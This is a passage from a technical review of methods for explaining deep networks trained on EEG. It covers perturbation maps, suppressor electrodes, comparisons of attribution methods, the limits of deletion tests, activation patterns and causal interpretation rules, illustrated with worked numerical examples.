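If the noise is uncorrelated, there are no false positives. If it is correlated and only two of the 38 electrodes carry the signal, the network uses the other 36 to measure the background, so each of those gets a small value. If 30 carry the signal, only eight are left to measure the background, and each of them ranks above every informative electrode.

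In the recordings of Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda, widespread signals made high-ranking false positives less likely, which suggests that the noise in those recordings did not have this structure. When only a few neighbouring electrodes share noise, even a signal at a single electrode can produce a large false positive next to it, because the ratio for one informative electrode and one neighbour is ρ.

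The strength of the signal does not appear in the formula. Making the signal ten times stronger multiplies all the weights of the best decoder by the same factor and leaves the map unchanged. An SVM behaves differently. Suppose that two channels record

x₁ = s·y + d and x₂ = d,

where the class y and the background d are each +1 or −1. For a signal strength s of up to 2, the SVM gives the channels weights of equal size and opposite sign, so it cancels the background completely. Above 2, the weight on x₂ is only 1/(s − 1) times as large as the weight on x₁. That is a quarter for s = 5 and a tenth for s = 11. The classes are then so far apart that the SVM has little to gain from removing the background.

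This may be why false positives disappeared in the planted recordings at high signal-to-noise ratios. The signal in the 8 × 8 images was never that strong. Its highest weight was 0.08, compared with 0.46 each for the distractor and the noise, so a model had to cancel noise to classify well. None of these experiments shows whether deep networks trained on EEG also stop using suppressors when the signal is strong.

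Weak signals cause a second kind of false positive. With only 116 trials, a classifier's weights contain chance errors that can exceed the weights on a weak signal. More trials would remove such errors but not the suppressors. The false positives that Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda found at low signal-to-noise ratios could be of either kind.

Scalp EEG is less favourable than their recordings because neighbouring electrodes share much of the noise and the signal in a single trial is usually weak. Volume conduction also spreads the signal over most of the head, so few electrodes are strictly uninformative and few values are strictly false positives. But a value can still have the wrong size or sign, as when movement slightly lowers alpha at C4 and the map is positive there. A benchmark that counts only high scores on uninformative features would miss such errors.

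## Comparison with other attribution methods

Most EEG studies use attribution methods developed for images. These methods often measure something different from the perturbation map, so two methods can rank the same features in opposite orders without either being wrong.

### Slopes and contributions

Suppose a network's score is y = 3a₁ − 4a₂, and in one trial the amplitudes are a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 0.5. Raising a₂ by one unit changes the score more than raising a₁ by one unit does. But in this trial, a₁ adds 6 to the score, while a₂ lowers it by only 2.

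| | a₁ | a₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 3 | −4 |
| Perturbation map | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| Contribution, compared with amplitudes of 0 and 0 | 6 | −2 |
| Contribution, compared with amplitudes of 2 and 1 | 0 | 2 |

The perturbation map and plain gradients measure slopes, while most other methods measure contributions, which depend on a baseline, the input the trial is compared to. In the last row, the baseline is an ordinary trial with amplitudes of 2 and 1. The contribution of a₂ becomes positive, because a₂ is lower than usual and so lowers the score less. A baseline of zero would mean that the rhythm is absent, which almost never happens in a real recording.

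### How the other methods work

Gradient saliency is the absolute slope of the class score with respect to each voltage in one trial, |∂yₖ/∂x_c(t)|. It is quick to compute but loses the sign. Gradient × input multiplies the signed slope by the voltage, which gives a contribution relative to a voltage of zero.

Integrated gradients averages the slopes along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the trial x:

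(x − x′) · ∫₀¹ ∂y/∂x at [x′ + α(x − x′)] dα.

The attributions for all features add up to y(x) − y(x′). A feature can get credit even if the score has levelled off and the slope at the trial itself is zero.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the class score and works backwards through the network. In each layer, it divides the relevance Rⱼ of a unit among the unit's inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

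Rᵢ = Σⱼ [aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₘ aₘwₘⱼ] · Rⱼ,

where aᵢ is the value of input i and wᵢⱼ its weight. DeepLIFT is similar but works with differences from a reference input.

Occlusion replaces one feature, for example by setting an electrode to zero, and records how much the output falls. Band removal does the same with a filter that removes one frequency band. Both methods can miss features that duplicate each other. Suppose a score is the larger of two amplitudes, and both are 8. Setting either one to zero leaves the score at 8, so occlusion gives both features a value of zero.

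Shapley values avoid this by considering every set S of the other features:

φᵢ = Σ_S w(|S|) · [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)].

Here f(S) is the output when only the features in S have their real values, and w(|S|) is a weight that depends on the size of the set. In the example with two amplitudes of 8, each gets a Shapley value of 4 if the baseline is zero. A perturbation map with noise of variance 1 would also show both, with correlations of about 0.61. Twenty features have about a million possible sets, so programs such as KernelSHAP evaluate only a sample of them.

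Optimised masks, such as those in the two EEG methods by Wang and colleagues, give high values to the parts of a signal that the network needs to keep its output unchanged.

| Method | One trial or dataset | Signed | Features named in advance | Baseline or replacement | Access to internals | Network runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation map | Dataset | Yes | No | No | No | 400 per trial |
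| Gradient saliency | One trial | No | No | No | Yes | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Integrated gradients | One trial | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Often about 100 of each |
| LRP | One trial | Yes | No | No | Yes | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Shapley values | One trial | Yes | Usually groups | Yes | No | Up to 2ᵈ for d features |
| Occlusion, band removal | Either | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 1 per feature and trial |
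| Frequency mask | One trial | No | Only the band width | Learned | Gradients | Up to 300 training steps |

A researcher can average the results of any single-trial method over a dataset, though signed values may then cancel.

*Perturbation-based methods for explaining deep neural networks* (Ivanovs, Kadikis and Ozols, 2021) describes the usual trade-off between methods that work backwards through a network, which are fast but need access to its internals, and perturbation methods, which work on any network but are slow. The perturbation map needs fewer runs than other perturbation methods when there are many features, because it changes them all at once. With 32,000 amplitudes, removing each one separately would take 80 times as many runs as a perturbation map.

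### Attribution in the frequency domain

Scores for individual voltages say little about rhythms. Shama and colleagues solve this by treating the inverse Fourier transform as an extra layer in front of the network. If x(t) = Σᵢ W(t,i) zᵢ, where the zᵢ are the real and imaginary parts of the Fourier coefficients, they convert the voltage scores A(t) into frequency scores:

Aᵢ = zᵢ · Σₜ W(t,i) · A(t)/x(t).

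This has been shown to work for LRP, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and a fast approximation of Shapley values. The derivation requires only that the transform be linear, so it applies to sound and other time series.

For gradient × input, the result is closely related to the perturbation map, and the ratio A(t)/x(t) is the slope of the class score with respect to the voltage. Adding the real and imaginary parts for a frequency gives its amplitude times the slope of the score with respect to that amplitude. A map with multiplicative noise estimates this quantity, averaged over noise and trials. With access to gradients, one can therefore compute a single-trial version of that map from one forward and one backward pass. However, Shama and colleagues average their frequency scores over electrodes, so opposite effects at C3 and C4 would cancel.

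*EEG-Xplain* (Ma and Wang, 2026) filters one frequency band out of one electrode's signal, uses the filtered signal as the baseline for integrated gradients, and adds up the scores over time. Integrated gradients always add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the original and filtered signals, so the result is the same as removing the band and measuring the change in output, which takes only two runs of the network.

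Another method, easyPEASI, replaces the Fourier coefficients of one band at one electrode with Gaussian noise and measures how much accuracy drops. Unlike the perturbation map, it discards the original signal in that band and perturbs one band at a time. It also doesn't show whether a stronger rhythm raises or lowers a class score.

### Head-to-head tests on EEG networks

None of the comparisons below included the 2017 perturbation map, but they show how well competing methods work, and some suggest how the map would have done.

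In *Towards best practice of interpreting deep learning models*, Cui and colleagues (2023) compared seven methods on two convolutional networks and three datasets, which covered imagined movement, reactions to errors, and drowsiness while driving. They repeatedly set a short stretch of one electrode's signal to zero and compared the change in the class score with the total attribution for that stretch. They also deleted the parts of each trial with the highest attribution and recorded the probability of the predicted class.

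Gradient × input, integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT did well, with median correlations with the score changes between 0.4 and 1, depending on the dataset and network. Deleting less than 10% of the signal pushed the probability below 0.2. Gradient saliency and two related methods, deconvolution and guided backpropagation, had median correlations near zero in most conditions, no better than random scores.

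Cui and colleagues conclude that these three methods may be unsuitable for EEG, but their own analysis of a linear network suggests that the methods do poorly because they measure slopes, while the deletion test measures contributions. Setting an input x with weight w to zero changes the score by −wx, which depends on the input's value as well as its weight. In the example with weights of 3 and −4, deleting a₁ lowers the score by 6 and deleting a₂ raises it by 2, but saliency ranks a₂ higher. EEG voltages also keep changing sign, so even a correct slope is little help in predicting whether deleting a voltage will raise or lower the score. A perturbation map of the voltages would probably fail this test for the same reason.

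Even the good methods were unreliable on individual trials. In the imagined-movement trials, correlations for the longest deleted stretches ranged from about 0.6 to 1 for one network and from 0.2 to 0.8 for the other. In one misclassified trial, deleting the highest-scoring electrode raised the probability of the predicted class from 0.60 to 0.98. Cui and colleagues recommend testing each single-trial explanation and reporting the test result alongside it.

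Ma and Wang tested six methods on five EEG foundation models. They replaced one channel at a time by its mean, and measured the rank correlation between the resulting fall in the output and each method's channel scores. These are the results for normal recordings in the Temple University Hospital data:

| Method | CBraMod | EEGMamba | LaBraM | EEGPT | BIOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.72 | −0.41 |
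| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.59 | −0.15 | 0.06 | −0.35 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.63 | −0.37 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.01 | −0.24 |
| LIME | 0.28 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.38 | – | 0.65 |

No method performs best in every case. Occlusion has an unfair advantage because the test is itself a form of occlusion, so its negative correlation for BIOT is surprising. Ma and Wang's occlusion scores probably add up the effects of masking short stretches of a channel, which may differ from the effect of replacing the whole channel at once. For pathological recordings, the correlation for occlusion on BIOT was 0.76, so even the sign of the correlation can depend on the class chosen.

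Agreement between methods, which Ma and Wang also treat as a sign of reliability, may only show that the network is close to linear. For a linear network, integrated gradients, LRP, Shapley values and occlusion all give w(x − x′) if they use the same baseline. In *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), a study of networks that detect depression, occlusion had the most consistent rankings, with a rank agreement of 0.428. That doesn't show that occlusion is reliable, because a method can consistently highlight the wrong features.

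The optimised masks also did well in the papers that introduced them. Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested their context-aware mask on emotion recordings from 32 people, using three networks with about 1,200, 12,600 and 281,000 parameters. They set the six highest-scoring electrodes to zero and measured how far accuracy fell. When they chose the electrodes separately for each trial, accuracy fell further with the mask's scores than with the gradient's. When they averaged the scores over all of a person's trials, the two methods were about equal for the smallest network, but the mask was better for the two larger ones.

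The gradient results were almost the same with and without averaging, which suggests that the gradients hardly changed from trial to trial. Wang, Zhu and colleagues see this as a weakness, because an explanation of a trial should depend on the trial. For a perturbation map it would be an advantage, because pooling trials loses little if their slopes are similar.

Wang, Yang and colleagues also tested their frequency mask on another set of emotion recordings, which had two classes. For EEGNet, accuracy was 84.9% after removing the half of the frequency components with the lower mask values, and 48.5% after removing the other half. With a separate mask for each trial, the accuracies were 72.6% and 50.8%. They found no comparable difference for easyPEASI.

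This test favours the mask, because the mask was trained to preserve the output when low-scoring components are replaced. The result also depends heavily on the training objective. Without the terms that penalise large masks and large replacements, removing the supposedly unimportant half left only 53.0%, while removing the important half left 73.1%. The frequency resolution is also coarse, since the mask has ten entries per electrode for a spectrum from −100 to 100 Hz. Each entry covers 20 Hz, so alpha and part of beta share a single value.

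*Beyond Flattened Tokens* (2026) adds a useful control, training networks again with shuffled labels. It removes single electrodes, 2 Hz frequency components or half-second stretches of signal, and measures the average absolute change in the probability of the correct class, in percentage points:

| What is removed | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| One electrode | 5.71 | 0.71 |
| One frequency component | 0.41 | 0.14 |
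| One stretch of time | 0.56 | 0.21 |

The electrode effects clearly depend on what the network learned from the labels. The evidence is weaker for frequencies and times, where more than a third of the effect remains. Part of the drop in these effects may also be automatic, since a network that has learned nothing useful may give similar probabilities for any input.

The same control would require a different measure for a perturbation map, because the map's overall strength does not necessarily shrink when the labels are shuffled. A researcher would instead have to check whether the pattern on the scalp disappears.

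### What deletion tests measure

Most of these tests delete features with high scores and treat a large fall in performance as evidence that the explanation is correct. Wilming and colleagues show why this is a problem if the data contain suppressors. In their example with one informative feature and one suppressor, they set the suppressor's weight to zero and calculate how much the squared error rises. The increase is

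α²c²s₁²,

where α is the weight of the informative feature, s₁ the standard deviation of its noise, and c the correlation between the noise in the two features. Deleting the suppressor therefore makes the model worse whenever the noise is correlated. Permuting its values instead doubles the increase.

Adding a third electrode to the earlier example with C3 and C4 shows how this can penalise a method that describes the data correctly. As before, C3 = d − s and C4 = d, where s marks right-hand trials and d is the shared background. The new electrode records s plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. It is the most informative of the three on its own, but the network doesn't need it because C4 − C3 gives s exactly.

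| Electrode | Correlation with the movement | Perturbation map | Accuracy without it | Accuracy without it, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | −0.24 | −0.71 | 50% | 69% |
| C4 | 0 | 0.71 | 60% | 71% |
| New electrode | 0.45 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

A method that ranked electrodes by their association with the movement would put the new electrode first. Deleting that electrode has no effect, so the method would appear to fail, while a method that ranked C4, the suppressor, first would appear to succeed. Retraining the network after each deletion, a common refinement, doesn't change either result.

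Haufe and colleagues conclude that deletion tests share the limits of the methods they are meant to evaluate. They list gradients, LRP, integrated gradients, Shapley values, LIME, permutation importance and the deletion test itself among the methods that assign importance to suppressors. Replacing the perturbation map with one of these would not make a claim about the data more reliable.

A good result in a deletion test is still only evidence that an explanation is faithful to the network, and the perturbation map offers no more than that. This evidence also depends on how the researcher deletes a feature. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Širca, Alimardani and colleagues (2026) dropped a random subset of channels, half of them on average, from the input of several foundation models. Setting the channels to zero lowered BrainOmni's accuracy by 12.8 percentage points, averaged over eight datasets, while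 leaving them out of the input lowered it by only 2.4 points. The losses for NeuroRVQ were 11.9 and 4.8 points, so much of the channels' apparent importance in both models was a reaction to the zeros.

Adding noise can also give different results from zeroing channels. BrainOmni was the most robust of the models when Širca and colleagues added strong white noise to every channel, but its performance dropped the most when they set channels to zero.

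A deletion can be hard to interpret even when its effect is clear. In two movement datasets, Širca and colleagues found that most of the models lost more accuracy without a set of control electrodes than without the electrodes expected to carry the movement signal. They attribute this to eye movements in the recordings, which is plausible, but deleting the control electrodes would also lower accuracy if the networks used them to subtract eye signals.

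A better test of a perturbation map would use small changes, since those are what the map describes. One could add fresh noise to the trials, use the map to predict how much each trial's score will change, and correlate the predictions with the actual changes. This would test how well the map describes the network without using it to predict the effect of losing an electrode's signal.

### Finding features nobody specified

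All of these methods score predefined features, such as voltages or amplitudes. In *New avenues for understanding what deep networks learn from EEG*, Schirrmeister and Ball (2025) tried to show what a whole network had learned without defining features first. They used the task of telling pathological from normal recordings.

Schirrmeister and Ball trained an invertible network, in which every step can also run backwards. The network represents each class by a cloud of points in its internal space, and running the centre of the cloud backwards produces an EEG signal typical of the class. The network classified 85.5% of the recordings correctly, so making it invertible reduced accuracy only slightly, if at all. A typical signal is hard to interpret, however, because a rhythm that appears in it need not predict the class by itself. They therefore also searched for signals at single electrodes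 that raise the probability of a class, averaged over real signals at the other electrodes, but found none for several electrodes.

They then trained a second network, small enough to draw in full, to imitate the first. The small network compares the EEG with 64 short waveforms, each with its own pattern over the scalp, and adds up the evidence. Its predictions matched the large network's 88.8% of the time, so it doesn't capture whatever produced the large network's other predictions.

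The typical signals differed unexpectedly below 0.5 Hz. A network trained only on these very slow changes still reached 75.4% accuracy, and a direct comparison of the recordings confirmed the difference. Normal recordings had larger amplitudes at the front of the head, and pathological ones at the sides. Schirrmeister and Ball suggest that patients may move their eyes less, which would mean the frontal difference comes from eye movements.

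The earlier perturbation maps of pathological EEG averaged over the whole delta band, from 0 to 4 Hz, so they could not show a separate effect below 0.5 Hz. A map with finer frequency steps might have shown it. The effect was noticeable in the typical signals without anyone having to choose that range, but establishing what the difference was took further analysis.

### Choosing a method

The perturbation map is a good way to find out how the strength of rhythms affects a network's scores on average, especially when gradients, which are usually faster to compute, are not accessible. It needs only inputs and scores, so it also works when part of the decoder is not differentiable. It shows the direction of each effect, requires no baseline, and covers all frequencies without anyone having to choose a band first.

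Input-perturbation correlation maps are a poor choice for explaining a single trial. Integrated gradients or LRP, converted to frequencies if necessary, can show what drove one decision. Cui and colleagues found individual trials in which a network treated an eye blink as evidence that the person had seen correct feedback. A pooled map might show an effect at frontal electrodes, but it couldn't show which trials contained the blink.

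Occlusion is a more direct way than input-perturbation correlation maps to answer practical questions, such as which electrodes a cheaper headset could omit. The researcher should retrain the network without those electrodes, because its response to zeroed inputs is weak evidence of how well it could perform without them.

Band removal can also reveal effects that do not appear in the map. For the earlier score y = −(a − 5)², removing the rhythm from a trial with an amplitude of 5 lowers the score by 25, while the map shows zero. Removing a few broad bands is therefore useful even after computing a perturbation map. If removing a band has a large effect but the map is blank there, the response may be curved, or its direction may differ between trials. Correlating the squared noise with the score change, or making a separate map for each class of trials, can help distinguish these cases.

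## Further evidence needed for a claim about the data

In the two-electrode example, the perturbation map is −0.71 at C3 and +0.71 at C4 whether alpha at C4 rises, falls or stays the same during the movement. A researcher has to check the recordings to find out which happens.

### Converting weights into an activation pattern

In their 2013 paper, Haufe and colleagues prove that every linear decoder has exactly one corresponding forward model. Its activation patterns are

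A = Σₓ W Σ_ŝ⁻¹,

where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the features, each column of W holds the weights for one estimated signal, and Σ_ŝ is the covariance matrix of the estimated signals. For a single estimated signal ŝ = w·x, the formula simplifies to

a = Σₓw / var(ŝ) = cov(x, ŝ) / var(ŝ).

Each feature's value is therefore its covariance with the decoder's output, divided by the variance of that output.

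In the example, the shared background d has a variance of 4. The movement signal s is 0 or 1 equally often, so its variance is 0.25. Multiplying the covariance matrix by the weights −1 and +1 gives

C3: 4.25 · (−1) + 4 · 1 = −0.25
C4: 4 · (−1) + 4 · 1 = 0.

The output also has a variance of 0.25, so the activation pattern is −1 at C3 and 0 at C4. The same calculation separates the three kinds of recording that gave identical maps, if the decoder's output is scaled to rise by 1 in right-hand trials:

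| Recordings | Perturbation map | Activation pattern |
|---|---|---|
| C3 = d − s, C4 = d | −0.71, +0.71 | −1, 0 |
| C3 = d − s, C4 = d − 0.2s | −0.71, +0.71 | −1, −0.2 |
| C3 = n₁ − s, C4 = n₂ + s | −0.71, +0.71 | −1, +1 |

Wilming and colleagues show that the pattern also gives the suppressor a value of zero in their two-feature example, no matter how strongly the noise is correlated.

The formula assumes a linear decoder, a linear forward model and estimated signals that are not redundant. For example, if the scores of two classes are exact opposites, Σ_ŝ has no inverse, so the researcher has to use one score or the difference between them.

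The decoder must also extract the signal cleanly, because any noise left in its output distorts the pattern. Suppose a decoder subtracts slightly too little background and computes 0.8 · C4 − C3, which equals s − 0.2d. It still classifies about 89% of the trials correctly, but its activation pattern is −2.56 at C3 and −1.95 at C4. The large value at C4 is false and comes from the leftover background. Haufe and colleagues suggest checking decoding accuracy before interpreting a pattern, but in this example 89% accuracy does not rule out a false value.

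If class labels are available, a researcher can more simply compute the covariance between each feature and the label, without fitting a decoder. For a decoder fitted by ordinary least squares, the activation pattern is proportional to this covariance. In a simulation with 64 channels, Haufe and colleagues found that activation patterns and the plain covariance correlated with the true pattern at 0.96–0.99, compared with 0.44–0.76 for classifier weights. The channel-label correlations matched the true pattern less closely than the covariance did, at 0.87, because strong noise in one of the two informative areas lowered the correlations there.

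Covariance isn't always the better choice. A large artefact that is only weakly related to the task can have a higher covariance with the label than a small brain signal that follows the task closely. Correlation would rank the brain signal higher.

A network's pattern can be estimated without a perturbation map. If the amplitudes are roughly Gaussian, Stein's lemma implies that multiplying the map by the amplitudes' covariance matrix gives nearly the same result as computing the covariance between each amplitude and the network's score in the original trials. This covariance is close to the 2017 study's companion map, computed for the class scores. The covariance's sampling error depends on the number of trials, so more perturbations can't reduce it.

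Activation patterns leave out suppressors and include informative electrodes that the network ignores, but they don't distinguish brain signals from eye signals. If people glance towards the hand they are about to move, the frontal electrodes are associated with the hand movement and belong in the pattern. Brain processes that merely accompany the one under study also appear in it.

A pattern of voltages can help locate its source. Haufe and colleagues extracted five alpha rhythms from the EEG of a person resting with closed eyes. For each rhythm, a single source in the head reproduced the activation pattern with a correlation of 0.96–0.98, and three of the five sources were at the back of the head. The weights for all five rhythms were largest at central electrodes, and the best single source correlated with them at only 0.27–0.56. Treating the weights as a picture of the brain would have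 placed those three rhythms in the wrong area. Locating sources this way relies on voltages from different sources adding up at each electrode. Amplitudes don't add up in this way, so the same linear model can't trace a pattern of amplitudes back to its sources.

### Patterns for nonlinear networks

A deep network has no single weight vector to convert. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, compute a pattern for every unit instead. Each unit forms a weighted sum y = w·x of its inputs, and many networks then set negative sums to zero. Such a unit only needs to remove noise from the inputs for which the sum is positive, so they estimate a separate pattern for these:

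a₊ = (E₊[xy] − E₊[x]E[y]) / (w·E₊[xy] − w·E₊[x]E[y]),

where E₊ is the average over inputs with a positive sum. PatternNet then works backwards through the network as in a gradient computation, but uses a₊ in place of the weights. PatternAttribution uses the product of each weight and its pattern value, which gives contributions instead of the signal itself.

Kindermans and colleagues tested the patterns on VGG-16, a network that classifies photographs. They subtracted each unit's estimated signal from its input and checked how well a linear function could still recover the unit's output from the remainder. Estimates based on the weights were little better than random directions in the higher layers, while the patterns removed much more of the information. Patterns of the a₊ type also did best in a deletion test. But the first test is about the units' outputs, not the true label, and methods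 can score better on deletion tests by crediting suppressors.

A small example shows that converting each unit separately can fail. Suppose the first layer of a network passes the amplitudes at C3 and C4 on unchanged, and the second layer subtracts one from the other. The second layer's pattern is correct, with −1 for the C3 unit and 0 for the C4 unit. But the C3 unit's own pattern is 1 at C3 and 4/4.25, or 0.94, at C4, because the two amplitudes share the background. PatternNet multiplies the two layers' patterns and gets −1 at C3 and −0.94 at C4, where the correct value is 0. PatternAttribution gives C4 a value of 0 because the C3 unit has no weight on C4.

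*Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) extends activation patterns to models whose score is a sum of curves, one for each feature. Its method, PatternGAM, uses a simple generative model to relate each feature separately to the model. The paper reports clear improvements over popular attribution methods on the image benchmark XAI-TRIS. An additive model can represent a score that peaks at a medium amplitude, but it can't represent how one electrode's effect depends on another electrode. Most deep networks can learn such interactions, so PatternGAM doesn't apply to them directly.

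PatternLocal, by Gjølbye and colleagues, works with any model but explains one example at a time:

1. Reduce the input to a manageable set of features, for example by grouping pixels into patches.
2. Fit a linear model to the network's behaviour around the example, with LIME or a similar method. This gives the local weights w.
3. Apply the linear model to the training data, which gives an output ỹ for each training example.
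4. Compute a = cov(x, ỹ) / (var(ỹ) + λ), giving training examples close to the explained one more weight. The constant λ stabilises the result when there are few of them.

Step 4 uses the linear model's output rather than the true label, because the label would explain the task regardless of what the network had learned.

Gjølbye and colleagues illustrate PatternLocal with three features, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, where the label is the sign of s₁ · s₂. The best classifier uses the suppressor x₃ to remove d from the other two features. When s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 0.5, the local weights are proportional to 0.5, 2 and 1.5, so x₃ gets a larger weight than x₁. PatternLocal changes the values to 0.5, 2 and 0.

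However, their proof uses the covariances of the full data, and weighting the training examples by closeness changes these. If d has a variance of 1 and the weighting is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the suppressor's value in the pattern is 29% of the largest value, compared with 75% in the local weights. With a standard deviation of 3, it is about 7%. In a very narrow neighbourhood, the features vary almost independently, so the pattern becomes nearly the same as the weights. A neighbourhood therefore has to be small enough for the linear model to fit but large enough to show how the noise is correlated.

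On XAI-TRIS, PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution methods when the class depended on a combination of two shapes and when the shapes moved. When Gjølbye and colleagues gradually replaced independent noise with correlated noise in the combination problem, the other methods got worse while PatternLocal stayed stable. But for moving shapes with correlated noise, two simple edge filters that don't use the network matched or beat PatternLocal, again helped by the shapes' sharp edges.

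The results for brain scans with artificial lesions are mixed. The error measure here is how far the importance would have to move to match the lesions:

| Method | All patches | Only patches with importance above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 |
| Laplace edge filter | 0.131 | 0.185 |

Even with the high threshold, 83% of PatternLocal's importance lay outside the lesions, partly because the patches didn't follow the lesions' outlines.

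These comparisons also favour PatternLocal in a way that real recordings would not. The researchers tuned each method's settings to bring its explanations close to the ground truth on a separate set of images. PatternLocal had four settings to tune, including LIME's, while several competitors had none. This tuning isn't possible with EEG, which has no ground truth. Gjølbye and colleagues also applied PatternLocal to EEG of imagined movements and describe the explanations as physiologically plausible, but plausibility is a much weaker test than a simulation.

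PatternLocal also needs training data in which the same feature means the same thing in every example. Brain scans in a standard position meet this condition, but ordinary photographs often don't. EEG amplitudes from one person's session should mostly meet it, since the electrodes stay in place and amplitudes don't depend on where a rhythm is in its cycle. Voltages do depend on this, and pooling data from several people adds differences in head shape and electrode position. A researcher with only 880 trials would also have to reduce 25,000 amplitudes to something like three bands at each electrode.

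### Comparing the map with the class differences

A perturbation map is more informative beside a map of the association between each feature and the class. Sebastian Weichwald and colleagues give rules for combining the two kinds of evidence in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*. They ask two questions about each feature:

- Is the feature associated with the experimental condition? This is what an encoding model tests.
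- Does the feature help to decode the condition when all the other features are available? This is what a decoding model tests.

The answers mean different things depending on whether the condition or the brain activity comes first. In a stimulus-based experiment, the condition comes first, as when a researcher randomly cues people to move one hand or the other. In a response-based experiment, the brain activity comes first, as when a researcher predicts a spontaneous movement from the EEG before it.

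| Associated with the condition | Helps decoding | Stimulus-based experiment | Response-based experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | An effect of the stimulus, direct or indirect | Possibly a cause of the response, or a result of a common cause |
| Yes | No | An indirect effect, through other measured features | Not a direct cause |
| No | Yes | Not an effect, but provides context | Not a cause, but provides context |
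| No | No | Neither an effect nor context | Neither a cause nor context |

A feature provides "context" when it helps to interpret another feature. C4 does this when it records only the background. If C4 − C3 already gives the movement signal exactly, an electrode that records that signal plus its own noise belongs in the second row.

Weichwald and colleagues object to calling context features confounds, because these features can be informative themselves. They mention an earlier study in which gamma activity helped decoding without being associated with the condition. Its researchers concluded that gamma activity influences the sensorimotor rhythm. That conclusion requires assuming that they had measured every relevant cause.

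The table shows only whether an effect is present, so signs need a separate check. Alpha over the right motor cortex in the 2017 study belongs in the first row because it was associated with right-hand movement and affected the score, but the two effects had opposite signs. If the cues were random, they caused the change in alpha.

The perturbation map is only rough evidence about the data. If two electrodes record the same signal and the network divides its weight between them, both appear on the map, although one would be enough. The map can also miss a helpful feature that this network failed to learn.

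Weichwald and colleagues applied their rules to the EEG of 17 people who were told either to rest or to plan a reaching movement. They split the signal into six components and measured the alpha power of each. All six were associated with the instruction, but only two helped decoding, one over the sensorimotor cortex and the other over the visual cortex. They concluded that at least one of these two was a direct effect of the instruction and that the other four were indirect effects.

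The conclusion about the four components depends on their having no detectable effect on decoding. The group-level p-values for their contribution were between 0.126 and 0.787, and the researchers treated anything above 0.10 as no effect. More data could show that the component with p = 0.126 does contribute. "Direct" also means direct only relative to the six measured components, so an unmeasured brain area could still lie in between.

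The rules assume that causes never cancel or combine so that an association disappears. Suppose a stimulus doesn't change the strength of two rhythms but determines whether they rise and fall together or in opposition. Each rhythm on its own looks the same under both conditions, so the rules would classify both as context despite this effect.

Adding the class differences to a map shows which highlighted features are suppressors, but not where an associated signal comes from. For example, if a cue arrow makes people look to one side, their eye movements change the signal at frontal electrodes. A reader using the first row of the table would correctly call this change an effect of the stimulus.

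### Retraining and repeating

A researcher can test whether a feature is needed for decoding by removing it and training a new network. This avoids unnatural zeros in the input and removes errors specific to one trained network. However, in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe and colleagues point out that removing a suppressor also lowers accuracy, even after retraining.

Training a network on one feature alone shows whether that feature is informative by itself. In the example with the additional electrode, accuracy is 60% with C3 alone, 50% with C4 alone and 69% with the additional electrode alone. A suppressor stays at chance when used alone, however much it helps when combined with other features. Features that are informative only together also stay at chance when tested one at a time, so it makes sense to test small groups as well. Brain-imaging researchers do this with the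 searchlight method, which trains a separate decoder on each small neighbourhood and maps the accuracies. High accuracy shows that there is information somewhere in that neighbourhood.

Detecting small differences in accuracy takes many test trials. With 200 trials and an accuracy of 90%, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, so a one-point drop from removing an electrode would probably be too small to detect. An electrode can also pick up the movement signal solely through volume conduction from elsewhere.

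Training several networks from different random starting weights shows which parts of a map are arbitrary, such as how weight is divided between neighbouring electrodes with nearly the same signal. Agreement between the maps doesn't rule out suppressors, because using them improves a network's predictions whatever its starting weights. In the 64-channel simulation from 2013, the classifiers' weights on an area without any signal were highly stable across 100 datasets and would have passed a significance test.

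Repeating the analysis across people guards against quirks in one person's recording, but a group result can hide large differences between people. In the study by Weichwald and colleagues, the sensorimotor component was significantly associated with the instruction in 15 of 17 people, but it significantly helped decoding in only 7, and the visual component significantly helped in 9. Some of this variation must be due to limited data, since each person contributed fewer than 500 samples. Repetition also doesn't guard against noise that has the same structure in everyone, because such noise would produce the same suppressors in each person.

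### Recordings without the suspected noise

A network that decodes glances and one that subtracts eye signals can have the same perturbation map. But in new recordings where people keep their eyes still, the first network's accuracy falls to chance, while the second works as well as before. An eye tracker should confirm that the eyes were still, because even a small glance could be enough for decoding.

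A researcher can also train a new network on recordings with little of the suspected noise and see whether the map changes. Suppose the shared background has variance D and each electrode has its own noise with variance v. The best linear decoder then gives C4 a weight D/(D + v) times the size of C3's. With v = 1, this ratio is 0.8 if D is 4 and only 0.09 if D is 0.1. So when there is little background noise, the suppressor C4 almost vanishes from the map, while an electrode that carries the movement signal stays.

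This check removes one suspected explanation at a time, so noise that nobody thought of may be in both sets of recordings. The new recordings may also differ in other ways, for example because keeping the eyes still takes effort and changes brain activity.

### Intervening on the source

A perturbation map is made by altering signals after they are recorded, whereas an intervention changes what produces them. Eye movements are easy to intervene on. A researcher can ask people to look left or right in random order while their hands rest, then run the trained network on the recordings. If the score for right-hand movement rises whenever they look right, eye movements affect the network's decisions. A real eye movement also reaches every electrode at its natural relative strength, unlike artificial noise added to one electrode.

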